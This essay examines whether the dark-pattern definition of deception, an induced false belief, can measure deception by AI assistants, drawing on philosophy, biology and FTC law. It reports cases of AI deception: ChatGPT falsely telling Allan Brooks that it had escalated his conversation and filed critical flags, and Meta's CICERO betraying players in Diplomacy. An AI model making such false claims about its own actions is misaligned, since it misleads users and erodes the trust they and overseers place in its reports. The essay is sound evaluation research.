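# Deception as an induced false belief: can the dark-pattern definition measure deception by AI assistants?

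## What dark-pattern research means by deception

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers, pressures or deceives its users, usually to the benefit of the service. Examples include a shop that adds insurance to an order without asking and a subscription that starts with one click but requires a phone call to cancel. Harry Brignull, a researcher of interface design, coined the term in 2010. In *Diving into the world of deception*, Brignull recalls the original definition as an interface "carefully crafted to trick users into doing things" such as buying insurance or signing up for recurring bills. Computer scientists, legal scholars and regulators have since taken up the subject, and California has written the term into its privacy law.

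Not every such design deceives. Researchers call a design deceptive if it induces false beliefs in users, so nobody has to establish what the designer was thinking. That makes the definition appealing for AI assistants, the systems that talk with members of the public or act for them, because it is very hard to determine what such a system believes or intends, while its users can clearly come to hold false beliefs. Whether the definition can support a measurement depends first on what it includes.

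### The definition and its six attributes

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) first worded the definition as a question about designs found in a crawl of about 11,000 shopping websites: does the design "induce false beliefs either through affirmative misstatements, misleading statements, or omissions"? *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021), a review of the field also led by Mathur, reworded the question as a statement that deceptive designs "induce false beliefs in users through affirmative misstatements, misleading statements, or omissions."

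The usual example is a phony countdown timer, which is a misstatement because the sale carries on after the clock reaches zero. A misleading statement can be literally true, as "only three left" would be in a shop that restocks every morning. An omission relies on what customers assume when information is missing. One wine seller in the 2019 study offered an $89 service that looked like a single payment, and only customers who clicked "Learn More" found out that it renewed every year.

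"Deceptive" is one attribute on a list of six. The 2019 list had five, and the 2021 review added disparate treatment.

| Attribute | What the design does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Puts a heavier burden on some choices than on others | One large button accepts cookies; refusing them takes another page |
| Restrictive | Removes choices that users should have | Customers can join online but cannot cancel online |
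| Disparate treatment | Disadvantages one group of users | Players who pay can skip challenges that others have to solve |
| Covert | Hides the way it influences the user | A decoy option makes a different option look better |
| Deceptive | Induces false beliefs | A countdown timer starts again when it runs out |
| Information hiding | Obscures or delays necessary information | A handling charge appears on the last page of the checkout |

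The first four affect the choices a user is given, and the last two affect the information. A design can have one of the first four and still be entirely truthful. Confirmshaming, for instance, words a refusal so that the user feels ashamed to click it ("No thanks, I like paying full price"), but the button doesn't misinform anyone. Nagging doesn't misinform anyone either, though it can be objectionable for other reasons. The grocery service Instacart, for example, kept beeping its delivery workers' phones until they accepted lower-paying jobs. The 2021 review points out an inconsistency in a 2018 taxonomy by Gray and colleagues, which defined dark patterns by their "deceptive functionality" but included nagging among them.

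A count of dark patterns in an assistant's behaviour can therefore include behaviour that isn't deceptive. For example, an assistant that pleads with a user not to log off applies pressure without necessarily causing a false belief. This is easy to miss because Brignull now prefers the term "deceptive pattern" and uses it as shorthand for designs that are deceptive or manipulative. Under the narrower 2019 and 2021 definition, a design is deceptive only if it induces a false belief.

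### Intent and choice

This definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, although most people would expect a definition of deception to do so. The wider field is divided on whether intent is necessary. The 2021 review compared 19 definitions of "dark pattern", 15 from researchers and four from official reports and legislation, and found designer intent in eight. That count may be too high, because two of the eight could apply to an interface whose effects nobody intended. The California Privacy Rights Act covers interfaces "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy". The DETOUR Act, a bill in the US Congress, would cover designs with either the purpose or the substantial effect of impairing users' decisions.

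The other 11 definitions have no common core that could fill the gap. Ten of the 19 do not mention benefit or harm, and nine do not name any characteristic of the interface. Together, the 19 list 13 ways a design might act on users, from confusing them to attacking them. The reviewers concluded that the field has a set of related concerns but no single definition.

Leaving intent out of the definition is practical because a researcher can watch a timer expire and check the price afterwards, but cannot watch a shop owner decide to mislead. Some shops in the 2019 study got their false stock figures from third-party plug-ins. Customers form the same false belief whether or not the owner who installed the plug-in knows the numbers are made up.

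The definition also leaves out the effect on users' choices, which Mathur and colleagues mention only when they explain their example, where shoppers who mistake a recurring sale for a limited one "may act differently if they knew". This effect is more central to their general account of dark patterns, as designs that lead users into decisions which, "if fully informed and capable of selecting alternatives, they might not make". The 2021 review traces the idea to two other sources. Philosophers of manipulation hold that manipulating people subverts their decision-making and denies them authorship of their decisions. From the standpoint of individual autonomy, an interface is objectionable if it causes users to make choices that they would not have made without it.

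Neither of these requires a false belief. Some philosophers think that manipulation has to be hidden from its target, but others, including Wood and Noggle, allow that it can happen in the open, through incentives that a person finds irresistible. A test for "false beliefs that change what the user chooses" therefore combines two separate ideas and is narrower than either. For example, a shopper who believes the phony timer but would have bought the mattress anyway counts as deceived under the 2019 and 2021 wording, but not under the combined test.

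The narrower test has some merit. People pick up small false beliefs all the time, and one that alters a purchase or a medical decision deserves more attention than one that alters nothing. Consumer law draws a similar line with its concept of materiality, under which a claim is material if it is likely to affect a decision. But the narrower test makes the judgment of an assistant depend on the user. The same false sentence would count against the assistant in one conversation but not in another where the user had already made up their mind.

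### Omissions and hidden information

Omission raises a different problem, because the list has a separate attribute, information hiding, for designs that obscure or delay what users need to know. Mathur and colleagues do not clearly separate this attribute from deception. They class hidden costs, which a site reveals only at the end of the checkout, as at least partly deceptive "and thus also" information hiding. They class limited-time messages, which say that a sale will end "soon" without giving a date, as information hiding but not as deceptive. Yet in the same passage they write that sites which withhold the deadline "misrepresent the nature of the offer", and it is hard to see how this misrepresentation differs from deception.

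One way to classify omissions is by whether they leave a person with a false belief or only a gap in knowledge. A customer of the florist ProFlowers who takes the first total for the full price has a false belief, because the site adds a $2.99 "Care & Handling" charge just before the customer confirms. A customer who reads that a sale ends soon has only a gap in knowledge, because they know that they don't know the date. This distinction fits the wording of the definition. It also means that nobody can classify an omission from the interface alone, because the classification depends on what people assume when they are told nothing.

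Brignull's example shows how unclear that is. London Gatwick Airport advises passengers to arrive two hours early for check-in and security, but does not mention that the only way from security to the departure lounge is through a long, winding shop. Brignull finds this "slightly deceptive", which seems fair if passengers believe the two hours are all for check-in and security, and less so if they have flown before and expect the shop.

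The problem is greater with assistants, because every answer leaves out nearly everything that could be relevant. If an assistant recommends a savings account without mentioning its withdrawal fee, it withholds that information from everyone who asked for a recommendation, but it induces a false belief only in those who assume there is no fee.

### Four parts and what it takes to measure them

Once the condition about choice is added and the question of intent kept apart, there are four things to establish about an assistant suspected of deceiving its user:

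- The assistant's conduct: what it said, did or left out.
- The user's belief: what the user came to think as a result, and whether that was false.
- The user's choice: what the user did that they would not have done otherwise.
- The speaker's own belief and intent: whether anything in the assistant amounts to taking the statement for false, and whether misleading the user served some goal.

Dark-pattern research defines deception as conduct that induces a false belief. If a user has a misconception before talking to an assistant and still has it afterward, the assistant did not induce it, so the definition does not count this as deception. This definition comes from the literature on manipulation and autonomy. It leaves out the speaker's state of mind, which many philosophers consider central to deception.

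Measuring deception in this sense requires conditions that an observer can check, a standard of truth, and a threshold. A survey sketched in the 2021 review illustrates all three. The gym chain Virgin Active had a sign-up form on which customers who wanted no marketing had to untick the first box and leave the second one ticked. A researcher could show people a screenshot of the form and ask what each box does. Their answers are observable, and how the form actually works determines which answers are right. The researcher would still have to choose the threshold, which is how few correct answers make the form a dark pattern, because no experiment can determine it.

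Researchers and regulators have picked different thresholds. The US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines on endorsements object to an undisclosed advertisement if it misleads "a significant minority of consumers", a test that requires no comparison with another advertisement. Luguri and Strahilevitz, two legal scholars, call an interface a dark pattern if it more than doubles the share of people who accept an offer under a neutral design. If 10 people in 100 accept under the neutral design and 25 in 100 under the suspect one, then 15 of those 25 would presumably have declined under the neutral design, so any one acceptance was more likely than not caused by the suspect design. If only 18 accepted, that would be true of just 8 of them, less than half, and the inference would fail. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* treats the doubling threshold as one option among many and argues that whoever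 sets a threshold must justify it on normative grounds.

A comparison also needs a neutral version of the page or conversation. This is often simple to make for a web page, since the designer can delete a countdown timer and leave the rest alone. It is harder for a conversation, because replacing one false answer with a true one may change the user's next question and everything after it.

An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give to a model, the trained system underneath an AI assistant, to measure something about it. The construct is the abstract concept they want to measure, such as mathematical reasoning or deception, which nobody can observe directly. Often an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, does the scoring instead of a human.

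*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to state an operational definition of the construct in advance, measure its sub-components separately, and check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance mainly covers tests of what a model can do and sets aside tests of how a model tends to behave, which include most tests of deception. The advice still applies to deception, and it is a good reason to keep the four parts separate, because a single "deception score" that mixes false statements with false beliefs and suspected motives would be impossible to interpret. The network also warns that automation creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can score easily. For deception,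 that is the assistant's conduct, because transcripts are plentiful and an LLM judge can read thousands of them. What the user believed afterwards is usually not in the transcript.

### The Brooks case

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, who had founded a recruiting business in Ontario, spent about three weeks and more than 300 hours talking to ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant. ChatGPT encouraged his belief that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. When he realised he had not, he wanted OpenAI to know what had happened. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the transcripts with Brooks's permission.

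*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) recounts that Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to hear of this immediately. ChatGPT said it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When Brooks doubted this and pressed further, ChatGPT replied that his language of distress automatically set off a critical moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked for the status of the report, and ChatGPT told him that several critical flags had been submitted and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

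OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not trigger a human review or see whether any automatic flag had been raised. A company spokesperson told Fortune magazine that the exchanges involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that OpenAI had since improved its responses to people in distress (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*). Brooks has sued OpenAI. The suit became part of a coordinated proceeding in the California courts on 3 February 2026, according to *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a page by Tech Justice Law, one of the two organisations that represent him.

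The transcripts record what ChatGPT said, and OpenAI confirmed that the claim of a manual escalation was false. The claim about automatic flags might have been true, but only by luck, because ChatGPT had no way of knowing.

Brooks's beliefs are much less clear. He was sceptical from the start, and his lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) that he demanded proof that ChatGPT was reporting itself and received more assurances. He asked for a status update, which suggests he at least partly believed a report existed, but he may also have been testing the story. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the messages so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to report itself. His reaction is evidence that the claims could persuade an informed reader, but it doesn't show whether they persuaded Brooks.

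The effect on Brooks's choice is no easier to establish. He eventually wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, after realising, by Adler's account, that ChatGPT was not going to help him. This suggests a delay, but it is unknown whether he would have written sooner if ChatGPT had told him that it could not file a report.

The messages alone cannot establish belief or intent, because they don't show whether anything in ChatGPT represented the escalation as impossible or whether the assurances served any goal. Brooks's lawyers write that ChatGPT "lied". Adler writes that what it told Brooks was "not true", and the transcripts and OpenAI's confirmation support this weaker claim.

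## What philosophers require before calling an act deception

The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines deceiving as "to cause to believe what is false". The dark-pattern definition is almost as broad, because it also sets no condition on the deceiver's mind. Most philosophers who write about deception do set such a condition, but they disagree about what it should be. Their disagreements show what measuring only the user's beliefs would leave out when assessing deception by AI assistants.

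### Why a false belief is not enough

In *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), James Edwin Mahon collects counterexamples to the dictionary definition of deception. A white object that looks red in a certain light gives people a false belief, but few would say that it deceives them. People can also cause false beliefs unintentionally. Steffi, who has heard of a talk on the philosopher David Lewis and the Christians, tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", and Paul concludes that it is about C. S. Lewis. In another version, she mistakenly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, and he believes her. Under the dictionary definition, Steffi deceives Paul in both cases.

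AI assistants cause both kinds of mistake. A user can misunderstand an ambiguous answer, as Paul did with "Lewis", or believe a false one.

The traditional definition also requires that deceivers cause the false belief intentionally and that they know or believe it is false. Steffi meets neither condition, so she did not deceive Paul under this definition. Philosophers who accept it say that she misled him, and they use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent.

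Thomas Carson proposed a weaker condition in 2010, under which the deceiver need only *not believe* that the claim is true. A case from Bas van Fraassen shows the difference. Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is. The bridge turns out to be dangerous. Michael fails the traditional condition because he did not believe the bridge was dangerous, but he meets Carson's because he did not believe it was safe either. In an example from Annette Barnes, Alyce puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden, where a shy real one also lives, to make sure that Evelyn thinks she has seen a rabbit. Evelyn telephones to say that she is looking at one. Evelyn is looking at the fake, but Alyce cannot know that, so Alyce does not believe that Evelyn is wrong.

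Mahon does not find these cases decisive, and Carson's own position is unclear. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, quotes Carson's definition with the weaker condition, while Mahon cites the same page of Carson for a version that keeps the stronger one.

The difference is large for AI assistants. ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that his messages had set off an automatic flag, though it had no way of knowing whether they had. If nothing in the system represented the claim as false, the traditional definition cannot apply. Carson's weaker definition could, which is one reason some researchers test language models for indifference to the truth. But Carson's definition still requires an intention, as in the bridge example, where Michael intends to convince Gertrude even if he doesn't care about the bridge.

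In *A Definition of Deceiving* (2007), Mahon rejects six earlier definitions and argues that deception must also work through the agency of the person deceived. His encyclopedia entry explains that the deceiver must produce the evidence that leads to the false belief. On this account, if Andrew operates on Ben's brain so that Ben believes there are vampires in England, Andrew has not deceived him. If Andrew writes a book that purports to prove it, and the book convinces Ben, he has. If Andrew only gets Ben to read someone else's book, he has not deceived Ben, because he did not produce the evidence.

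That last verdict is hard to accept if Andrew chose the book because he knew it would fool Ben. The same rule would also be lenient on an assistant that searches the web, which could deceive a user by writing a false summary but not by choosing a false page for them to read. Dark-pattern researchers are stricter, and count false stock figures against a shop's design even if an outside company's plug-in generates them.

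### Lies, palters and silence

Philosophers call "deceive" a success verb because nobody has deceived anyone until someone holds a false belief. Lying doesn't require this. On the most widely accepted definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. If Sophie tells Nicole that she has no homework, knowing that she does, and Nicole doesn't believe her, Sophie has lied without deceiving Nicole.

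A lie can also fail to deceive because it turns out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, Fascist guards interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, so he says that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta lied to them, but he did not deceive them about where Gris was, because what they came to believe was true.

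Accusations of lying and of deceiving therefore need different evidence, and counting the false statements in a transcript is not enough to prove either. Brooks's lawyers wrote that ChatGPT "lied". To prove this, they would have to show what ChatGPT took to be true and what it intended, but not that Brooks believed it. To prove deception in the traditional sense, they would also have to show that he held a false belief as a result. The dark-pattern definition requires evidence of the false belief and its cause, but nothing about ChatGPT's mind.

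It would also miss deception that involves no false statement. Suppose John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Her answer is a palter, a true statement made so that the hearer will infer something false. Mahon's other examples include Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship", which was in the present tense, and an academic who books a hotel room as "Dr.", hoping the staff will expect a wealthier physician.

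An LLM judge that checks Mary's sentence against the facts would pass it. To catch the palter, the judge would need John's question and some idea of what he would conclude from the answer. Frederick Schauer and Richard Zeckhauser hold that a palter must succeed in deceiving. Mahon disagrees and counts a palter, like a lie, as an attempt that need not succeed. The "misleading statements" in the dark-pattern definition must mislead someone but need not be intended to, so they only partly overlap with palters.

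Deception also does not require a statement. Immanuel Kant's example is a man who packs his bags as though for a journey in order to catch a thief. Someone can also deceive by wearing a wedding ring or a police uniform. Similarly, an AI assistant that displayed a progress bar while doing nothing would give the user a false belief that no sentence in the transcript stated. The person deceived may also be an eavesdropper rather than the person addressed.

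Silence can also deceive, but philosophers who follow the traditional definition say it can be a *lie* only if it already works as a signal. In the 1987 California case *People v. Meza*, a prospective juror did not raise his hand in answer to questions put to the group. The court took this as a "no" and found him guilty of perjury. His silence was an answer because everyone in the room knew what an unraised hand meant. If a user asks an assistant to recommend a savings account, its silence about withdrawal fees has no such clear meaning. But if the user asks for all the fees and the assistant lists two of three, leaving out the third amounts to denying that it exists.

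### Causing, sustaining and preventing beliefs

In 1977, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan distinguished four ways a person's beliefs can go wrong, of which gaining a new false belief is only one. They held that a deceiver can cause each of them by acting ("commission") or allow it by failing to act ("omission"). The examples below mostly follow Mahon's account of their scheme.

| What happens to the person's beliefs | By commission | By omission |
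|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | Writing a book that persuades a reader that England has vampires | Letting a colleague believe a report that the chief executive resigned over ill health, knowing it was mismanagement |
| Keeps a false belief | Reassuring someone who was about to see their mistake | Not correcting a child who believes in Santa Claus |
| Loses a true belief | Distracting a forgetful person so that a memory is gone for good | Not preventing the distraction |
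| Never gains a true belief | Hiding the newspaper page that reports an earthquake | Not mentioning the earthquake |

Chisholm and Feehan called the upper two rows positive deception and the lower two negative deception. Mahon doubts that negative deception is deception, since it leaves people ignorant rather than mistaken. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a company erases its clients' memories of past relationships, and it seems wrong to say that this deceives them. Similarly, the ProFlowers customer is mistaken, whereas the shopper who knows only that a sale ends "soon" is ignorant of the exact time.

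The second row has much wider support. Carson, Mahon and others accept that people deceive when they cause someone to go on believing a falsehood. Under Chisholm and Feehan's test, this happens when the person would have lost or given up the belief if the deceiver had not acted. The dark-pattern definition seems to leave this out by using the verb "induce". For web pages the gap may not matter much, since few shoppers arrive already convinced that a sale ends at midnight. But users do bring misconceptions to assistants, and an assistant that agrees with a misconception can do as much damage as one that introduces a new one.

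Comparing the user's beliefs before and after the conversation would show no change in such a case. The measurement should instead compare the conversation with one in which the assistant corrected the user, or at least did not agree. For example, each time Brooks questioned the report to OpenAI, ChatGPT gave him further assurances. If he was about to stop believing in the report, those assurances sustained a false belief, and a measure that counted only new beliefs would miss it. There is a good case for reading "induce" to include "sustain".

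The two literatures use "omission" differently. A parent who says nothing about Santa Claus may have had no part in creating the child's belief, but a florist that leaves a handling charge out of the first total wrote the page the customer relies on. Mathur and colleagues mean the florist's kind of omission. An assistant commits it when it gives a partial answer that the user takes for a complete one. Failing to correct a mistake that the user mentions in passing is closer to the parent's silence, and whether it counts as deception depends on whether assistants have a duty to correct people. The dark-pattern definition, as worded, imposes no such duty.

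### Whether deception can be accidental

Chisholm and Feehan also held that people can deceive unintentionally, and Mahon lists Raphael Demos, Gary Fuller, Jonathan Adler and Bernard Gert as agreeing. He lists Leonard Linsky, Barnes, Carson, Jennifer Saul and others as holding that deception must be intentional. Cohen says the "vast majority of thinkers" require intention.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-deception* (1998) rejects the majority view on the basis of ordinary usage. People say "Unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car", where "deceived" just means "mistaken", and "deceive" has a matching active sense. This argument is not very strong, because someone who has forgotten where the keys are is "deceived" in this sense even though nobody has deceived them. We can therefore learn little from the passive use about what a deceiver has to do.

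The dispute is partly about words, since both sides agree that Steffi gave Paul a false belief and could record it in the same way. The substantive part is how to distinguish deception from error. The traditional definition does this by requiring intention. A definition that drops intention needs another way to distinguish them, or it must count every honest mistake as deception.

The replacement becomes urgent with AI systems. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) restates the standard view that accidentally misleading someone is not deceiving them, and notes that attributing beliefs, goals or intentions to even the most advanced models is controversial. It mentions the option of a weaker definition, such as Christian Tarsney's, based on misleading effects on users. But it objects that such a definition fits poorly with attempts to detect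 deception from a model's internal workings, because those attempts assume that the internal states matter. This is a problem for researchers who study the inside of models, but much less so for someone who wants to know what happened to the user.

### Deception in animal signals

Biologists have long had to define deception without appealing to intention. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, use this case to pose a dilemma for philosophers who study human deception. A definition that requires intention excludes the firefly, but merely dropping that requirement leaves no way to distinguish deception from error.

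The usual answer in biology is to replace the intention with a benefit. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, set out the conditions as follows:

1. One animal, the receiver, picks up a signal from another, the signaler.
2. The receiver's response is to the signaler's advantage, and it would be the right response if the signal had its usual meaning.
3. On this occasion, what the signal usually means is not true.

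Biologists use the term functional deception for behavior that has the effects of deception but not necessarily the mental states behind it. For example, low-ranking capuchin monkeys give the alarm call for a predator when there is none, and get more food while the dominant monkeys are distracted. Observers can work out what the call means because it usually accompanies a predator and because other monkeys respond to it as they should to a predator. If a monkey calls because it has mistaken a shadow for a predator, and does not benefit, Searcy and Nowicki classify the call as an error. A benefit here is an increase in the representation of the animal's genes in later generations.

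This definition depends on what the receiver does and does not mention belief, so it is closer to the added condition about the user's choice than to the dark-pattern definition. Under Searcy and Nowicki's conditions, a fake timer does not deceive a shopper who would have bought the mattress anyway, because the timer produced no response from which the shop gained.

Biologists also disagree about silence. Marc Hauser counts an animal as deceptive if it benefits from failing to give a signal it would normally give. Searcy and Nowicki are doubtful. They imagine an animal that calls only when it finds more food than it can eat. The others would be better off hearing about every find, but the animal breaks no convention by staying quiet about the smaller ones. As in the juror's case, silence misleads only where an established practice gives it a meaning.

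### The objection that the functional account counts too much

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave the functional account a mathematical form in 2010. A signal *m* carries information about a possible state of the world *q* if it changes the probability of *q* from the receiver's standpoint. The amount is

I(m, q) = log₂ [ P(q | m) / P(q) ],

where P(q) is the probability before the signal and P(q | m) the probability after it. The result is positive if the signal makes *q* more likely and negative if it makes *q* less likely. A signal is misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. It is deceptive if signalers send it systematically, to their own benefit and at the receiver's expense.

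Treating beliefs as probabilities captures partial changes in belief that an all-or-nothing account misses. A big bet in poker may not convince an opponent that the player has a strong hand, but it can create enough doubt to make the opponent fold. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis accept Skyrms's use of probabilities and agree that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits its sender, but they argue that his formula also picks out many signals that are not deceptive.

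Their example is an imaginary species in which females are equally likely to be terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic. An amphibious female signals that she is either terrestrial or amphibious, which changes the male's probabilities for the three types from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Mating on dry land is worth 10 to him if she is terrestrial and 0 if she is amphibious. Mating in the water is worth 0 if she is terrestrial and 10 if she is amphibious, and mating on the beach is worth 8 either way. Land and water each average 5, so he chooses the beach, where he gets 8 and she gets 10. If he had known her type, he would have chosen the water, where he would have got 10 and she would have got 2.

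Under Skyrms's formula, she has deceived him, because her signal raised the probability of a false state, "terrestrial", from 1/3 to 1/2 (about 0.58 bits of misinformation) and she gained at his expense. But her signal was true. It raised the probability of the true state by the same amount and ruled out the third state, so he knows more than he did, though less than she could have told him.

Testers can easily make the same mistake with an assistant. If they ask a user about only one false claim before and after a conversation, an honest answer that rules out one of three possibilities can look like deception, because the user becomes more confident in the false one that remains. Testers have to score the user's beliefs about all the possibilities together. They also need a fairer baseline than Skyrms's, which compares the male with a male who knows everything. By that standard, almost any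 incomplete answer that happens to suit the speaker is suspect.

Martínez takes this objection further in *Deception as Cooperation*. He treats the sender and receiver as jointly managing a communication channel, and finds that theories like Skyrms's classify some perfectly cooperative arrangements as deceptive, even though neither party exploits the other.

Artiga and Paternotte make the opposite objection, that the standard account leaves out real deception. Some deceivers gain nothing, and some send no signal, like the cichlid fish that plays dead to attract scavengers and then attacks them. They propose that deception requires only a state whose *function* is to misinform. A trait's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why selection preserved it. In a later paper, *Deception as mimicry*, they defend this theory and argue that relying on signaling games led other researchers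 toward the wrong definitions. Human examples support their claim that deceivers need not benefit. A visitor who tells a dying person a comforting falsehood deceives that person and may gain nothing.

### Two definitions for AI

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, call an AI system deceptive if its behaviour regularly gives people false beliefs and makes sense as the pursuit of some aim other than the truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. They do not require intention, because it is hard to say whether AI systems have beliefs and desires at all.

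Their best example is CICERO, a system that Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England against any such invasion, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. The order of the messages rules out the innocent explanation that CICERO promised in good faith and changed its plans later, and this is clear without looking inside the system. CICERO's best-known falsehood is weaker evidence. After its servers had been down for ten minutes, it told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The claim was plainly false and may have won some trust, but a single remark does not show a pattern.

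The condition about an outcome other than truth excludes less than it appears to. Park and colleagues count imitating text as such an outcome, and they classify language models' tendency to repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles may lead to arthritis, as a form of deception. Developers train language models largely to predict text and to give answers that people like, so most of the models' regular errors could qualify. A philosopher in Carson's tradition would call the claim about knuckles a mistake rather than deception. The user has the same false belief either way, but the distinction matters to a developer deciding what to fix.

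*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition directly from the study of animal signals. A signaler sends a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the action benefits or could benefit the signaler, if the action is rational given the receiver's belief, and if that belief differs from the signaler's own. Like the biologists' definition, this one does not require intention.

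The condition about differing beliefs causes trouble because it compares the receiver's belief with the *signaler's*, and the survey allows that the receiver's belief may be true. Ibbieta's guards formed a belief that he did not share, acted on it rationally, and released him. By these conditions he deceived them about where Gris was, although their belief was true. More seriously, the definition was meant to avoid questions about a model's mind, but this condition requires testers to find out what the model believes. Elsewhere the survey describes deception as inducing false beliefs, and its account of "sustained deception" over many steps compares the receiver's beliefs with the truth. That version is easier to apply because testers can look up the facts.

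The survey's method for separating deception from hallucination, the term for fabricated or unfaithful output, is more useful. If an assistant invents references only because it lacks real ones, Chen and colleagues call this an error, even if users occasionally reward the assistant for references that look impressive. They call it deception if the fabrications become more likely as the reward for them increases, recur reliably in similar situations, and change what users believe and do. Testers can check these conditions by varying the reward, repeating the situation, and comparing users who see the fabrication with users who don't. The conditions are a workable substitute for intention, but a single conversation cannot provide the evidence for them. Brooks's transcripts, for example, cannot show whether ChatGPT would have offered fewer assurances if they had been less effective at keeping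 him in the conversation.

What counts as a gain is less clear for an assistant than for a monkey. The survey suggests that continued use and good evaluations could count. These benefit the company that runs the assistant at least as much as the assistant itself, which brings the definition back toward dark patterns, where the interface is only a means for the service to profit.

The dark-pattern definition keeps the requirements that the hearer has a false belief and that the speaker played a role in causing it. It drops those about the speaker's belief, intention and benefit. This makes it much easier to apply to an assistant, but it cannot distinguish deception from an honest error that a user believes. Requiring the false belief to affect the user's choice would restore the receiver's response, which the functional account includes. It would not solve this problem, because an honest error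 can also change a user's choice.

| Definition | Conditions on the hearer | Conditions on the speaker | What the dark-pattern definition keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Comes to believe something false | Causes the belief | Both |
| Traditional | Comes to believe something false | Causes the belief intentionally; knows or believes it is false | The false belief and its cause |
| Carson's weaker version | Gains or keeps a false belief | Causes this intentionally; does not believe the claim is true | A gained false belief and its cause; a kept one only if "induce" includes "sustain" |
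| Mahon | Gains or keeps a false belief on the basis of evidence | Produces the evidence intentionally; knows or truly believes that the belief is false | As for Carson |
| Chisholm and Feehan, broadest version | Gains or keeps a false belief, or loses or never gains a true one | Causes or allows this, with or without intent | A gained false belief and its cause; no need for intent |
| Searcy and Nowicki | Responds as if something false were true | Sends the signal; benefits from the response | The signal's role as cause; the response only if the test adds a condition about choice |
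| Park and colleagues | Comes to believe something false | Causes such beliefs systematically, in pursuit of an outcome other than truth | The false belief and its cause, without the pattern or the outcome |
| Chen and colleagues | Acts rationally on a belief that differs from the speaker's | Sends the signal; gains or could gain from the action | The signal's role as cause, and the belief if it is false; the action only if the test adds a condition about choice |

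## What consumer law requires: a likely false impression that matters to a decision

Regulators have acted against deception for decades without having to prove what the deceiver believed. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. In October 1983 the agency wrote to a congressional committee to explain what it takes "deceptive" to mean. That letter, the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), condenses earlier decisions about mouthwash, used cars and encyclopedias into three elements:

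1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers decide or do about a product or service.

Two commissioners dissented, but the FTC was still using the same test three decades later, in its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015). The test's elements correspond to the assistant's conduct, the user's belief and the user's choice. None concerns the speaker's own belief or intent.

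### What counts as misleading

The dark-pattern definition concerns false beliefs that people actually hold. The FTC asks only whether a practice is likely to mislead, "rather than whether it causes actual deceptions", so it can act before an advertisement has deceived anyone. This makes Allan Brooks's case easier to judge. Nobody can now establish how far he believed that ChatGPT had reported his conversation to OpenAI, but under this test it is enough that an ordinary user in his position would probably have believed it. The messages made even Steven Adler hesitate, and most users know much less about OpenAI than he did.

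The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, or in the words of one court, by "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". The label on Listerine mouthwash had the line "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a line that mentioned colds and sore throats. The FTC found that the two lines together gave buyers the message that Listerine could prevent or cure colds because it killed germs. Someone who checked only the germ claim would have missed that message. An LLM judge that scores an assistant's answer one sentence at a time can make the same mistake, and it would pass a palter like Mary's remark about Valentino's illness.

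Disclaimers are part of the net impression, but they often fail to correct it. Readers may see a false headline and never reach the fine print. Listerine's advertisements included a statement that the product did not prevent colds absolutely, followed by a promise of fewer colds. In the FTC's view, the statement corrected nothing. But the FTC accepted that the text of a contest advertisement had corrected its misleading headline, because people had to read the text to enter. Many assistants display a standing notice that they can make mistakes. Under these precedents, the notice would probably do little to offset a specific and confident falsehood, whereas a correction in the next sentence of the answer might remove the false impression entirely.

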